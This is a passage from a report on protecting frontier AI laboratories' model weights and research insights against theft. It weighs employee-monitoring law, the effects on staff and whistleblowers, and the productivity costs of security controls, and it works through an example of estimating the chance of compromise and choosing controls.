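California is stricter about private accounts. Employers may not ask for the password to a worker's personal social media, which the law defines to include email and other online accounts, but they may ask for content from such an account if they reasonably believe it is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. Most employers may not use credit reports either, but jobs with access to trade secrets are exempt, so a laboratory could lawfully check the credit reports of many of its researchers if it follows the notice and consent rules.

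UK data-protection law requires employers to have a lawful basis for monitoring staff, to tell them clearly about it and, where the risk to them is high, to write an impact assessment. In its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the Information Commissioner's Office gives keystroke monitoring as an example of high-risk processing and accepts secret monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it somewhat easier to justify processing data to detect crime or protect national security, though the processing must still be necessary.

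The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) works in much the same way. An employer can rarely rely on workers' consent, because people who fear for their jobs cannot refuse freely, so it usually has to show that its legitimate interest outweighs their privacy. National law adds further limits. In Germany, a works council must agree before an employer introduces monitoring technology, and in 2017 the Federal Labour Court rejected keylogger evidence because the employer had installed the program without a concrete suspicion. The EU's AI Act also bans AI systems that infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, which would rule out a tool that tries to detect disgruntled researchers on video calls.

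The leading European judgment on workplace monitoring is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the employer recorded his messages for about a week. It then confronted him with a 45-page transcript, which included intimate messages to his fiancée, and dismissed him for using company equipment for private purposes. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held by 11 votes to 6 that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life. They had not established whether the employer had warned him in advance that it might read his messages, or whether a less intrusive check would have been enough.

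Courts must now ask whether the employer gave notice, how far the monitoring went, what justified it, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, what happened to the employee as a result, and what safeguards existed. The judgment matters in the UK and every EU country because they all belong to the same human rights convention. The company had banned private use of its computers, but the court held that such a ban does not remove all privacy at work, so a laboratory cannot justify monitoring with a staff handbook rule alone.

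The French regulator, CNIL, dealt with remote work more directly in December 2024, when it fined a small property company €40,000. The company had installed software on some employees' computers to track their work from home. The software took regular screenshots and recorded employees as inactive after 3 to 15 minutes without typing or mouse movement, and the company could reduce their pay for that time. CNIL objected that screenshots could capture private messages and passwords. It also found that the company had not done an impact assessment or properly informed staff. A laboratory protecting model weights has a better reason to monitor staff, but its screenshots would capture the same kinds of private material.

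Family members have no employment contract and have never received the employer's notice. If a laboratory installs monitoring software on a shared home computer or collects logs from the household's router, it gathers data about a spouse's medical searches and a child's games. Under European law, it becomes responsible for that data. According to the ICO's guidance, workers expect more privacy at home, and monitoring there is more likely to capture family life. In California, secretly recording a confidential conversation without everybody's consent is a crime, so switching on a home laptop's microphone is very risky. The simplest way to comply is to monitor only equipment the laboratory supplies and keep the family's traffic off it.

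### How monitoring affects staff

Most research on workplace monitoring concerns employers who want to increase output. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2023) combined 94 samples covering 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but it did find more stress among monitored staff. Staff had better attitudes where the monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

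Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples and found similar results. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress and about zero with performance. Monitored staff also reported slightly more misconduct, such as deliberately working slowly, with a correlation of 0.09. These correlations are small, since one of 0.11 explains only about 1% of the differences in stress between people. Some employers may also have introduced monitoring because of misconduct.

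*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel and colleagues, 2022) examines whether monitoring leads to rule-breaking or the reverse. In a survey of more than 100 American workers, those who were monitored reported more rule-breaking. The researchers then gave about 200 other workers tasks on which they could cheat, and the half who were told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more. The researchers attribute this to people feeling less responsible for their own conduct when they feel watched. The effect was weaker when staff thought their employer treated them fairly.

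Monitoring aimed at theft has a better record. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants whose owners installed software that flagged suspicious transactions. Theft fell and sales rose, mostly because existing staff changed their behaviour. This is closer to what a laboratory wants, because the software monitored only transactions at the till. But the software has many chances to catch a waiter who steals repeatedly. A researcher needs to steal the weights only once, and an intelligence service may have promised to protect her afterwards.

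None of these studies took place at an AI laboratory, so they are weak evidence of how highly paid researchers with many other job offers would react. They do suggest that a laboratory should not expect monitoring to raise productivity, and that it should explain what it monitors.

### Whistleblowers

An employee who is gathering evidence of wrongdoing can look much like a thief to a monitoring system, because she opens documents outside her usual work, saves copies and contacts people outside the company. Even if the laboratory never punishes anyone for gathering such evidence, she may decide not to report a danger because she cannot be sure who is reading her messages.

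In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of whom signed anonymously, published an open letter asking for anonymous ways to raise concerns about AI risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had complained to OpenAI's board about weak security, has said the company's stated reason for dismissing him was that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers for comment. A company may regard such sharing as a leak while the employee regards it as ordinary consultation, and the transfer log would be the same in either case.

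There is little direct evidence that workplace monitoring deters whistleblowers. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles about terrorism-related subjects fell after the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance, which suggests that people avoid even lawful reading when they think they may be watched. The effect could be stronger at work, because an employer can dismiss someone for what they read more easily than a government can prosecute them for it, but nobody has measured it at an AI laboratory.

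Security teams reasonably reply that if staff could copy confidential files to private accounts whenever they claimed a good motive, thieves would claim one too. Ding told Google's investigator that he was only keeping evidence of his work. Protecting a laboratory's weights also protects the public, and someone who wants to report an unsafe model does not need a copy of it.

That last point is persuasive for monitoring access to weights, but much less so for monitoring messages. Logging every request to copy a checkpoint hardly affects a whistleblower, while searching chat and email for signs of disloyalty affects her a great deal and does little to prevent copying. The two sides disagree mainly about internal documents, which can be both valuable secrets and the only proof of misconduct.

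Whistleblowers have some legal protection. US trade-secret law shields a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain managers. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. A work laptop that records keystrokes can reveal who wrote a report, so employees should be able to use the channel from their own phones, and an outside firm should run it.

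### Less intrusive designs

A laboratory can often block risky actions instead of monitoring staff for them. If work laptops cannot upload to personal accounts, the security team does not need to read what staff upload there. The team also needs to know much less about the people who use the model weights through an interface if it returns only short results.

A laboratory can concentrate its strictest monitoring on dedicated devices. A researcher who opens the weights on a machine with no email or private browsing loses little privacy when the laboratory records every command. Her everyday laptop can then have ordinary security software and nothing that captures her screen. She should know which machine is monitored more strictly, and the laboratory should not use the security records to judge how hard she works.

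The laboratory can hide employees' names from its analysts at first. An analyst sees that "employee 731" sent 129 new files to an outside account, and can find out who that is only if somebody from the legal or privacy team agrees. Multi-party authorisation, which protects the weights, then also protects staff privacy. The laboratory should log the analysts' searches too, since a person who can look up any colleague's activity is an obvious target for a spy and may be tempted to look up a former partner.

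Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. Deleting everything after 90 days would limit the harm from misuse or a leak, but it would have destroyed Google's evidence against Ding, whose last uploads in the main series were almost eight months old when investigators found them. A workable compromise is to keep brief records of transfers (the account, the file's name and size, the destination and the time) for two or three years, and to delete any captured content within weeks unless an investigation needs it.

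When an alert leads to a person, the investigator should check the records before the interview. In Ding's case that would have meant looking at past uploads, login locations and any business he publicly ran. Those checks intrude on one person for a specific reason, and they might have prevented the download Ding made after he signed his statement. If the investigator finds nothing, the laboratory should close the case, tell the employee what happened and keep the alert out of her personnel file.

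## What the restrictions cost researchers

Researchers lose four main things to security controls: time spent waiting for approval, tools they can no longer use, the choice of where to work, and conversation with other teams. Most controls cause mainly one of these losses.

| Control | Main loss | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a second person, access that expires | Waiting | Researchers who often open checkpoints |
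| Approved-program lists, package reviews, bans on outside coding assistants | Tools | Almost everyone who writes code |
| Weight access only on site, office-only work | Choice of where to work | Carers, disabled staff, people with long commutes, engineers on call at night |
| Project clearances, rules on what staff may discuss | Conversation across teams | Newcomers, and researchers whose work spans several projects |

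### Waiting for approval

Suppose a researcher runs a series of small tests. Each takes 20 minutes, and she needs another 10 to read the result and change the code, so she can finish 16 in an eight-hour day. If every test also needs an approval that takes 15 minutes, she can finish only 10. If the approver answers requests once a day, the researcher can finish only one test a day. Preparing several tests at once recovers some of the time, but only when the tests don't depend on each other's results.

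A two-hour wait for approval adds only 0.4% to a three-week training run, so a laboratory can use slow approvals for large runs. It should let small tests start without approval on machines that can't release the weights. The 24-hour delay that RAND suggests at SL4 also has little effect on most researchers, because it applies to the code that controls access to the weights, and they rarely change that code.

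### Losing packages and coding assistants

For algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a parallel scale, ISL1 to ISL5, based on the same five kinds of attacker. At ISL3, somebody must review and approve each outside package that the laboratory uses for training, deployment or data handling. If a project relies on 300 packages and each review takes an hour, the reviews take one person more than seven weeks. A shared list of approved packages lets later projects use the same ones immediately. The reviews most delay researchers who want to try code published last week.

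At ISL4, developers working with sensitive insights may not use coding assistants that send data to an outside vendor. A frontier laboratory can run its own model on its own network, so it loses much less than a small company that rents one. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an assistant that can read all the code may also reveal one project's secrets to people working on another. A laboratory that separates its projects would have to give each one an assistant that can read less of the code and is therefore less useful.

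ISL5 would allow the most sensitive algorithms to run only on system software with a mathematical proof of correctness, such as the seL4 microkernel. Most machine-learning tools are written for Linux, so researchers would have to adapt them or do without.

### Losing the choice of where to work

The best evidence on hybrid work comes from a randomised trial at Trip.com, a large Chinese travel company. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) describes the trial, which ran from August 2021 to January 2022 with 1,612 engineering, marketing and finance staff. Staff with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others had to come in all week.

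Over the six months, 7.2% of the office group quit, compared with 4.8% of the hybrid group. The data are compatible with a true reduction anywhere from almost zero to about twice that size. Among women, 9.2% of the office group and 4.2% of the hybrid group quit. Managers quit at about the same rate in both groups. The researchers found no difference in performance reviews or promotions over the next two years, or in the lines of code that 653 engineers wrote. Trip.com estimated that lower turnover saved it millions of dollars, according to Stanford University's *Hybrid work is a win-win-win for companies, workers* (2024).

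If a laboratory with 200 researchers ended hybrid work and saw the same difference, about five more would leave every six months. Their departures would also be a security problem. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could obtain insights through former employees. An office rule meant to protect insights could therefore lead some researchers to resign and take those insights to a competitor.

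Unlike Trip.com, which gave its staff more freedom, a laboratory would be taking it away. *Return to Office Mandates and Brain Drain* (Yuye Ding and colleagues, 2024) studied companies that did this, using the employment histories of more than three million people at large American technology and finance companies. Turnover rose by 14% on average after a company ordered staff back to the office, with larger increases among women and senior employees, and vacancies took longer to fill. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because companies chose when to issue the orders and some may have wanted people to leave.

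Some people with disabilities can't take on a commute in return for higher pay. Bloom, Dahl and Rooth (2024), in *Work from Home and Disability Employment*, estimated that the growth of home working explains about 80% of the rise in full-time employment among Americans with physical disabilities since the pandemic. Working in a guarded room adds another difficulty because devices that send data by radio are banned there, including many hearing aids and glucose monitors. The laboratory needs a way to approve medical equipment before hiring someone who depends on it. In the US and the UK, it may also be legally required to let a disabled employee work from home unless the job really has to be done on site.

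Restrictions on remote work make on-call duty harder for parents. An engineer at home can fix a fault at night while her children sleep, but if she has to go to a guarded room, she must find a babysitter first. Remote restarts and paid night shifts at the site would spare her most of these trips, and parents should be able to decline the shifts without harming their careers.

The strictest levels would also affect whom a laboratory can hire. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include travel approval, reviews of publications and social media, and a duty to report relationships that could expose an employee to pressure. Remote access would be allowed only from a few approved offices. At ISL5, staff might have to live on or next to the site, and only people with one country's security clearance could access some insights. The think tank MacroPolo found that 37% of top AI researchers at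 American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in the United States and 38% in China. A first degree doesn't establish citizenship, but limiting work on an insight to cleared Americans would probably exclude a large share of the people best able to improve it.

### Losing conversation across teams

Yang, Holtz and colleagues, in *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, studied how communication changed when Microsoft sent nearly everyone home in March 2020. They had records of more than 61,000 American employees' emails, messages, calls and meetings, but not the contents. About 18% of staff already worked remotely, according to the University of California, Berkeley's *When everyone works remotely, communication and collaboration suffer, study finds* (2021). The researchers used them as a comparison group to separate the effects of remote work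 from those of the pandemic.

Remote work cut the share of collaboration time that employees spent with people outside their own group by about 25%. Employees also added new collaborators more slowly, though contact within groups grew. Much of the change came from colleagues working remotely, so an employee who returns to a half-empty office regains only part of the lost contact. The study measured who communicated with whom, so it can't show whether the work got worse.

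In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) compared the results of local and remote collaboration, using 20 million research papers and 4 million patents. They called a paper disruptive if later work tended to cite it without also citing the older papers it had built on. The share of disruptive papers fell from 28% for teams in one city to 22% for teams more than 600 kilometres apart. Most of that gap disappeared when they adjusted for differences in field, period, team size and authors, which left shares of 20.4% for local teams and 19.5% for distant ones. The adjusted shares for patents were 58.2% and 56.5%.

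A loss of 3% or 4% is small, but Lin and colleagues also found that the same scientist was less likely to help conceive the research when working with distant colleagues (51% of papers) than with local ones (63%). The study counts a team as remote if its members were in different cities, so two colleagues who work from home in San Francisco would count as local.

Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth (2024), in *Employee innovation during office work, work from home and hybrid work*, studied ordinary technical staff at HCL, an Indian IT company, by counting the ideas that more than 48,000 employees submitted to an internal suggestion system. When everyone worked from home, the number of ideas stayed about the same, but the company shared fewer of them with clients and clients rated fewer of them highly. The number of ideas fell by 22% when HCL moved to hybrid work, and it fell most in teams whose members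 came in on very different numbers of days.

The 22% figure is rough. After allowing for seasons and a long-term trend, the researchers estimate a fall of about two-thirds, so the result depends heavily on assumptions about what would have happened anyway. HCL also moved all its staff at once, which leaves no comparison group. The average employee submitted one idea in nine years, so the study is weak evidence about people whose whole job is to have ideas.

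Even a few blocks between teammates can reduce the feedback they give each other. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, studied software engineers at a large American company with two buildings a few blocks apart. Engineers in the same building as their whole team received 22% more written feedback on their code than those with a teammate in the other building. The engineers who were near their whole team also wrote less code, especially the senior ones, who spent time helping others. A laboratory that moves half a team into a secure building might lose feedback in the same way.

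More recent evidence suggests that who remote employees work with matters more than how much they communicate. *Experienced teammates increase productivity in remote work*, published in March 2026, examined a fully remote Japanese company. Employees produced more when their teammates had been at the company longer, and the effect was larger for new employees. More communication had no such effect. A laboratory that splits its staff into small cleared groups should therefore put an experienced employee in each one.

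None of these studies measured frontier AI research under security restrictions. They compare homes, offices and cities where people could talk freely about their work and open the same files, so they are a poor guide to the effects of requiring staff to work in the office while also imposing project clearances. Much of the benefit of an office seems to come from talking to people in other teams, which the clearances forbid. A laboratory that introduces both may lose staff who want to work from home without getting much more conversation between teams.

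### Why insights are harder to wall off than weights

Most researchers can do their jobs without accessing the weights, but they discuss, write down and combine insights all day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect restrictions on insights to conflict more sharply with productivity than restrictions on weights.

If 200 researchers can all talk freely, they form 19,900 possible pairs. Dividing them into five closed groups of 40 leaves only 3,900 pairs, or about 20%. Most of the lost pairs would have had little to discuss, but nobody knows in advance which conversations would have been useful. Somebody working on training data may have the answer to a problem in model design. Separate groups can also repeat each other's failed experiments, because they also keep secret what doesn't work.

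At ISL2, managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it. ISL3 introduces formal compartments, each a group of secrets with its own list of authorised people, and ISL4 gives each compartment separate encryption keys. At ISL5, people in the most sensitive compartments may not belong to any other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this particularly difficult in AI research because researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas.

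OpenAI seems to have had this problem under much looser restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that the company's project clearances slowed work across teams. Staff at first had access to "everything or nothing", and the company later eased the rules. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds the objection that fewer people can improve a model if fewer are allowed to know how it works.

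Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, gives a less gloomy account. According to Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution*, he found the company very secretive, with some chat workspaces restricted to people with permission, but quick to make decisions and change direction. Some secrecy is evidently compatible with fast work, although one engineer can't know how much faster the company would have been without it.

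In his 1975 talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described young soldiers at the wartime nuclear laboratory who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the calculations were for. They completed three problems in nine months. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, then got permission for Feynman to tell them about the bomb, and they completed nine problems in the next three months. Feynman credited the soldiers' enthusiasm and the better methods they invented, but they had also gained practice, so openness can't account for the whole ninefold improvement.

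Feynman also described how workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant stored material in ways that risked a nuclear chain reaction, because secrecy rules had kept them from learning that water makes such a reaction easier to start. An AI laboratory could make a similar mistake if the people testing a model for dangerous behaviour aren't allowed to know how their colleagues trained it.

Record-keeping can also be expensive. In July 2004, Los Alamos National Laboratory stopped nearly all its work after two classified computer disks appeared to be missing, and some activities did not resume for months. Investigators concluded that the disks had never existed and that staff had only made inventory labels for them. Estimates of the cost ran as high as $370 million. A laboratory that carries data out of a guarded room on numbered disks should decide beforehand how much work to stop if a disk appears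 to be missing.

Chip designers often work through virtual desktops that keep confidential manufacturing files off their laptops, and whole teams did this from home during the pandemic. The same arrangement would probably hinder AI research more, because AI researchers keep installing new tools, while chip designers mostly use a stable set of commercial ones.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a laboratory that thinks attackers mainly want its weights could reasonably aim for level 4 protection for the weights and only level 2 for its insights. This would spare most researchers the worst restrictions but would leave the insights open to a determined insider.

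### Where RAND's experts disagree

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little burden at the first two levels, a noticeable burden at ISL3, and changes to how the whole organisation works at ISL4 and ISL5. In RAND's 2024 report on weights, the most disputed measures at SL4 and SL5 were those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and culture. The experts gave very different estimates of both the costs and the benefits.

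The disagreement about insights had narrowed by the 2026 report. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was necessary and expensive, but they differed over whether a particular laboratory's secrets were worth the expense. Experts from traditional cybersecurity also questioned the value of soundproofing and radio shielding, which experts from intelligence agencies mostly considered essential against a hostile state.

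The experts agreed more about which measures belong at each level of weight security than about which ones contribute most to security. A laboratory trying to save research time therefore can't tell which burdensome rule it could safely drop. Some experts thought that SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If either group is right, the extra restrictions at SL5 add very little protection.

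The 2026 study also relied mostly on security specialists. RAND lists only one of the 20 workshop participants as having expertise in AI research. The group's judgment of how attackers behave deserves more weight than its estimate of how much a rule would slow researchers down. A laboratory can get a better estimate by trying a rule with one team for a month and counting completed experiments before applying it to everyone.

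### Falling behind less careful rivals

Many people in the industry worry that a careful laboratory will lose to less careful competitors. If restrictions slow its research by 10%, each year it falls another 1.2 months behind where it would otherwise have been. Its best people may leave for a competitor with fewer rules, which then builds the most capable models first and may take less care with their safety. Will DePue's remark that AI leaders can't give up speed for security reflects this pressure.

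Defenders of the restrictions reply that speed is worth little if a rival can steal the result. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stolen insights could save an adversary years of work. Faster research would then also speed up the thief's work, and the thief pays none of the research costs and may remove the model's safeguards.

Both arguments can be right. Restrictions preserve a laboratory's lead if they delay its research by fewer months than they are expected to save by preventing theft. The table shows how much they must reduce the yearly chance of a theft to break even.

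| Research slowdown | If a theft costs 3 months of lead | If a theft costs 12 months of lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (about 10 minutes a day) | 8 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| 10% (about 48 minutes a day) | 40 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| 25% (two hours a day) | 100 percentage points | 25 percentage points |

Security keys and managed laptops take staff a few minutes a day, so they are easy to justify. Closed compartments that make staff lose two hours a day are justified only if theft is likely and would help the thief a great deal. In the worst case in the table, compartments break even only if they prevent a theft that was otherwise certain.

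How many months of its lead a laboratory loses to a theft depends on who the thief is. A rival that is nearly level gains little from stealing, while one that is two years behind could catch up at once. The argument for speed is therefore strongest against close competitors that are unlikely to break in, and the argument for security is strongest against a state that is behind and willing to steal. A laboratory usually faces both kinds of rival, and slowing down helps all its competitors, while a theft may help only one.

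The table also covers only the laboratory's lead. If a stolen model could help somebody build a biological weapon, the public has reason to want stronger protection than the laboratory would choose for itself. Common rules would make stronger protection easier to accept, since a laboratory would not fall behind competitors under the same restrictions. It would still be at a disadvantage against laboratories in countries that don't adopt the rules.

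## Choosing a set of controls: a worked example

Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 staff, 400 of whom can read the weights of its best model. They use ordinary managed laptops, and most work from home for part of the week. The numbers in this example are invented unless a source is named.

### Who can reach what

The security team should start from permissions, because job titles are a poor guide to access. It exports a list of every account that can read a checkpoint, then adds the administrators of single sign-on and of the encryption keys, because they can grant themselves access even if they never open a checkpoint. The list should also include contractors, emergency accounts and coding agents.

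Next the team compares the list with the system logs. Only 150 of the 400 people used their access in the past 90 days. Of these, 110 opened checkpoints only because their evaluation or fine-tuning tools load the whole model. The other 40 need the files themselves or run the systems that protect them.

Algorithmic insights need a separate list. In this laboratory, 1,200 people can read the research code.

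### The chance of at least one compromised device

Let p be the chance that an intruder takes over a given device within a year, and n the number of devices that can open the weights. Each device escapes with a chance of 1 − p. If the devices are independent, all of them escape with a chance of (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one doesn't is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With an illustrative p of 0.5%, P is about 87% for 400 devices and about 18% for 40. If those 40 are dedicated machines with a p of 0.1%, P falls to about 4%.

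In the formula, n is the number of devices, not people, so if each of the 400 people can also open the weights from a second computer, n is 800 and P rises to 98%. For the research code, with 1,200 laptops, P is 99.8%, and the laboratory should expect about six compromised laptops a year. It is safer to assume that an intruder can already read some of the code, and to limit how much any one account can open.

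### What real infection rates add

Published infection rates are a weak substitute for the invented 0.5%. The security company OpenText (2026) reports 2025 infection rates of 2.67% for business PCs and 4.97% for consumer PCs. These two groups roughly correspond to managed and personal devices. A year earlier the rates were 2.39% and 3.07%. The consumer rate rose from 1.3 to 1.9 times the business rate in one year, so there is no stable figure for how much safer a managed device is.

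| Devices that can open the weights | p = 0.1% | p = 0.5% | p = 2.67% (business PCs) | p = 4.97% (consumer PCs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 33% | 87% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 150 | 14% | 53% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 40 | 4% | 18% | 66% | 87% |

The two right-hand columns are probably too pessimistic. OpenText (2024) describes its long-running series as a count of malicious files reaching the computers its software protects. That would include files the software removed before they did any harm, but it leaves out malware the software didn't recognise, which is the kind that got onto the CircleCI engineer's laptop. OpenText also sells the protection it is measuring.

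Even the unit of measurement is uncertain in places. *Key insights from the OpenText Cybersecurity 2026 Threat Report* (Moffitt, 2026) states that over 90% of endpoints (computers and similar devices) in very large organisations encountered malware. OpenText's summary instead states that 90.5% of the organisations did, which is much more consistent with a rate of 2.67% per PC.

Rates also vary widely between employers. eWeek's *Study Finds Up to One-Fifth of Business Computers Harbor Malware* reports that the security company Damballa found rates from 0.1% to 18.5% in the second quarter of 2014. With 40 devices, P would range from 4% to almost 100%.

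A laboratory could try to measure its own rate. In *Measuring Security Practices and How They Impact Security*, DeKoven, Randall and colleagues (2019) monitored about 15,000 computers for six months and looked for clear evidence of compromise, which is much closer to the rate used in the formula. But 2,000 laptops with a true p of 0.5% would produce only about ten compromises a year, and even if the team found every case, a count of ten would be compatible with a p from about 0.2% to 0.9%. For 40 dedicated devices with a p of 0.1%, the laboratory would wait 25 years on average for one compromise, so it can't measure that rate.

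### Why one poisoned package breaks the formula

OpenText's figures also show that infections are not independent. At 2.67% per PC, the formula gives a company with 501 PCs a more than 99.99% chance of at least one infection, yet nearly a tenth of companies that size or larger had none. Some companies are better protected than others, and a single malicious file can reach many computers at one company.

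A poisoned software package is the extreme case. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that one gets into a library that everyone with weight access installs. Cutting the number of people with access from 400 to 40, or to four, doesn't change that 5%. With 40 dedicated devices, this risk raises the total chance of a compromise from about 4% to about 9%, and a poisoned package would compromise all 40 machines at once.

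A shared compromise weakens two-person approval even more. If two approvers' laptops each have an independent 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year, an intruder controls both in one year out of 40,000. If both install the same poisoned package, the intruder controls both in one year out of 20. The second approver should therefore use a machine with no research packages installed.

### From a compromised device to a stolen model

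Most infected laptops never lead to the theft of anything as valuable as model weights. The intruder has to notice what the laptop can reach, get from it to the weights, and then get the files out before anyone intervenes. If those steps succeed 20%, 50% and 30% of the time, 3% of compromised devices lead to stolen weights. With 400 devices, each with a yearly probability of compromise p of 0.5%, the yearly chance of a theft is about 6%, compared with an 87% chance that at least one device is compromised.

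These percentages are guesses, and public data do not provide better ones. SecurityWeek reports that 54% of ransomware victims had credentials in collections gathered by infostealers, many of them taken from devices the employer did not manage. SOCRadar cites a more recent finding that 50% of victims had a credential or infostealer leak within 95 days of the attack. Both figures give the share of victims that had a leak. The laboratory needs the share of leaks that lead to a break-in, which could be tiny even if every break-in began with a leak.

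### Controls against routes of attack

The table rates each control against six ways to steal weights. "Stops" means the control defeats the usual form of the attack if the servers enforce it without exceptions. "Slows" means the thief needs more time or skill, or is more likely to get caught. The ratings are judgments based on the break-ins and standards described earlier.

| Control | Infected home computer | Copied session token | Malware on work laptop | Poisoned package inside a job | Account taken over through a server | Dishonest insider | Cost to work | Cost to privacy |
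|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only managed devices can connect | Stops | Stops | No effect | No effect | Slows | No effect | Low | Low |
| Physical security keys | Slows | No effect | Slows | No effect | No effect | No effect | Low | None |
| Device-bound sessions | Slows | Stops | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Low | None |
| Dedicated device for weight access | Stops | Stops | Stops | No effect | Slows | No effect | Medium | Low |
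| Always-on VPN and work-only home router | Slows | Slows | Slows | No effect | No effect | No effect | Low | Low |
| Waiting period and review for packages | No effect | No effect | Slows | Slows | No effect | No effect | Medium | None |
| Narrow permissions for coding agents | No effect | No effect | Slows | No effect | Slows | No effect | Medium | None |
| Fewer people with access, which expires | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows | Medium | None |
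| Second person approves full copies | Slows | Slows | Slows | No effect | Slows | Slows | Medium | Low |
| Interface that never returns weights | Stops | Stops | Stops | Slows | Stops | Stops | High | None |
| Cap on outgoing data | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows | Low for most research | None |
| Access only from a guarded room | Stops | Stops | Stops | Slows | Stops | Slows | High | Medium |
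| Logs and alerts on weight access | Slows | Slows | Slows | No effect | Slows | Slows | Low | Low |
| Screen and keystroke recording | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Slows | Low | High |
| Meeting new staff in person | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Slows | Low | Low |

The interface has the most "stops" ratings in the table, but it protects against dishonest insiders only if they have no other way to reach the weights. Most of the ratings would be worse if the controls had to protect algorithmic insights instead of weights.

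A laboratory should check that it has at least one control in every column. RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack does not compensate for a gap in another. At SL3, RAND also calls for two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. Device-bound sessions and a managed-device check don't count as two layers against malware on a work laptop, because the infected laptop passes both. An interface and a hardware cap on the cluster's output come much closer to meeting the requirement.

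### Controls for three groups of staff

The 1,600 general staff include engineers, managers, lawyers and recruiters, and none of them can access the weights. They get managed laptops, security keys and device-bound sessions, and they can work from anywhere. The laboratory blocks uploads to personal accounts and provides an approved AI assistant. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) shows the need for one. It found that 67% of the people using AI services on company devices did so through non-company accounts, and that source code was the type of data they most often submitted in violation of company rules.

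The 360 researchers who run jobs make up the rest of the original 400. They can still train, test and query models but can no longer read the files. Their laptops are more tightly restricted, and their code runs on remote machines that hold no weights. New packages are held for a few days, each job has its own identity, and coding agents get only the permissions a task requires. They can still work from home, which is the main reason to spend money on a good interface.

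The last 40 people handle weights or control access to them. Each gets a dedicated device, and the laboratory records every command run on it. Copying a full checkpoint requires a second person's approval. RAND's SL3 also calls for extensive screening every six months for people with weight access, which is much more intrusive than anything the other 1,960 face. The laboratory should tell candidates about this screening before they accept the job.

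People will move between groups. A researcher who needs the files for a two-week investigation can borrow a dedicated device and get access that expires when the investigation ends. Without such a procedure, managers will ask to put her in the top group permanently, and that group will soon grow from 40 people to 80.

### What it costs

Two $50 security keys for each of the 2,000 staff cost $200,000. Device management at $8 a month per laptop adds about $190,000 a year, and 40 dedicated sets at $1,750 add $70,000. The hardware and its management cost about $460,000 in the first year.

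Staff time costs far more. If ten engineers spend a year building the interface, at $400,000 each, that costs $4 million. If the 360 researchers each lose 2% of their time, at $1 million a year each, the laboratory loses another $7.2 million. The 40 people with dedicated devices might lose 10% of their time, worth $4 million at the same rate.

The security team is the largest item. Under RAND's SL3, it should have at least two dozen people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger, which is 100 people here. At $400,000 each, they cost $40 million a year. Only part of that is a cost of the new controls, because the team would protect the whole company and some of its members are presumably employed already. The laptops are the cheapest part of the system, but the laboratory also needs people to investigate alerts.

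Cutting the researchers' lost time from 2% to 1% would save $3.6 million a year, nearly eight times the hardware bill. A few engineers whose only job is to make the controls less annoying could easily pay for themselves.

### Recalculating the risk

The laboratory can now repeat the theft estimate after each change. The table uses the guesses above and two new ones. The first is that an intruder on an interface user's laptop has a 0.1% chance of stealing the model through a flaw in the interface. The second is that a stricter data cap cuts the chance of getting the files out by two-thirds.

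| Change, added to those above it | Yearly chance of theft through a staff device |
|---|---|
| None: 400 people on ordinary managed laptops | 5.8% |
| Remove the 250 unused permissions | 2.2% |
| Move all but 40 people to the interface | 0.8% |
| Give the 40 dedicated devices | 0.3% |
| Tighten the cap on outgoing data | 0.1% |

The final 0.1% is too uncertain to quote as the laboratory's risk, but the order of the rows is more reliable. If p were five times higher, every figure would rise four- or fivefold, but the same changes would still remove most of the risk.

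In the last row, more than half of the remaining risk comes from the 360 interface users, so the next dollar should go to finding flaws in the interface. The table also leaves out the shared poisoned package. If one gets into the jobs that load the weights, then under the same guesses that adds another 0.1 percentage points, which doubles the total, and more dedicated laptops would not reduce this added risk.

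### Criminals, insiders and states

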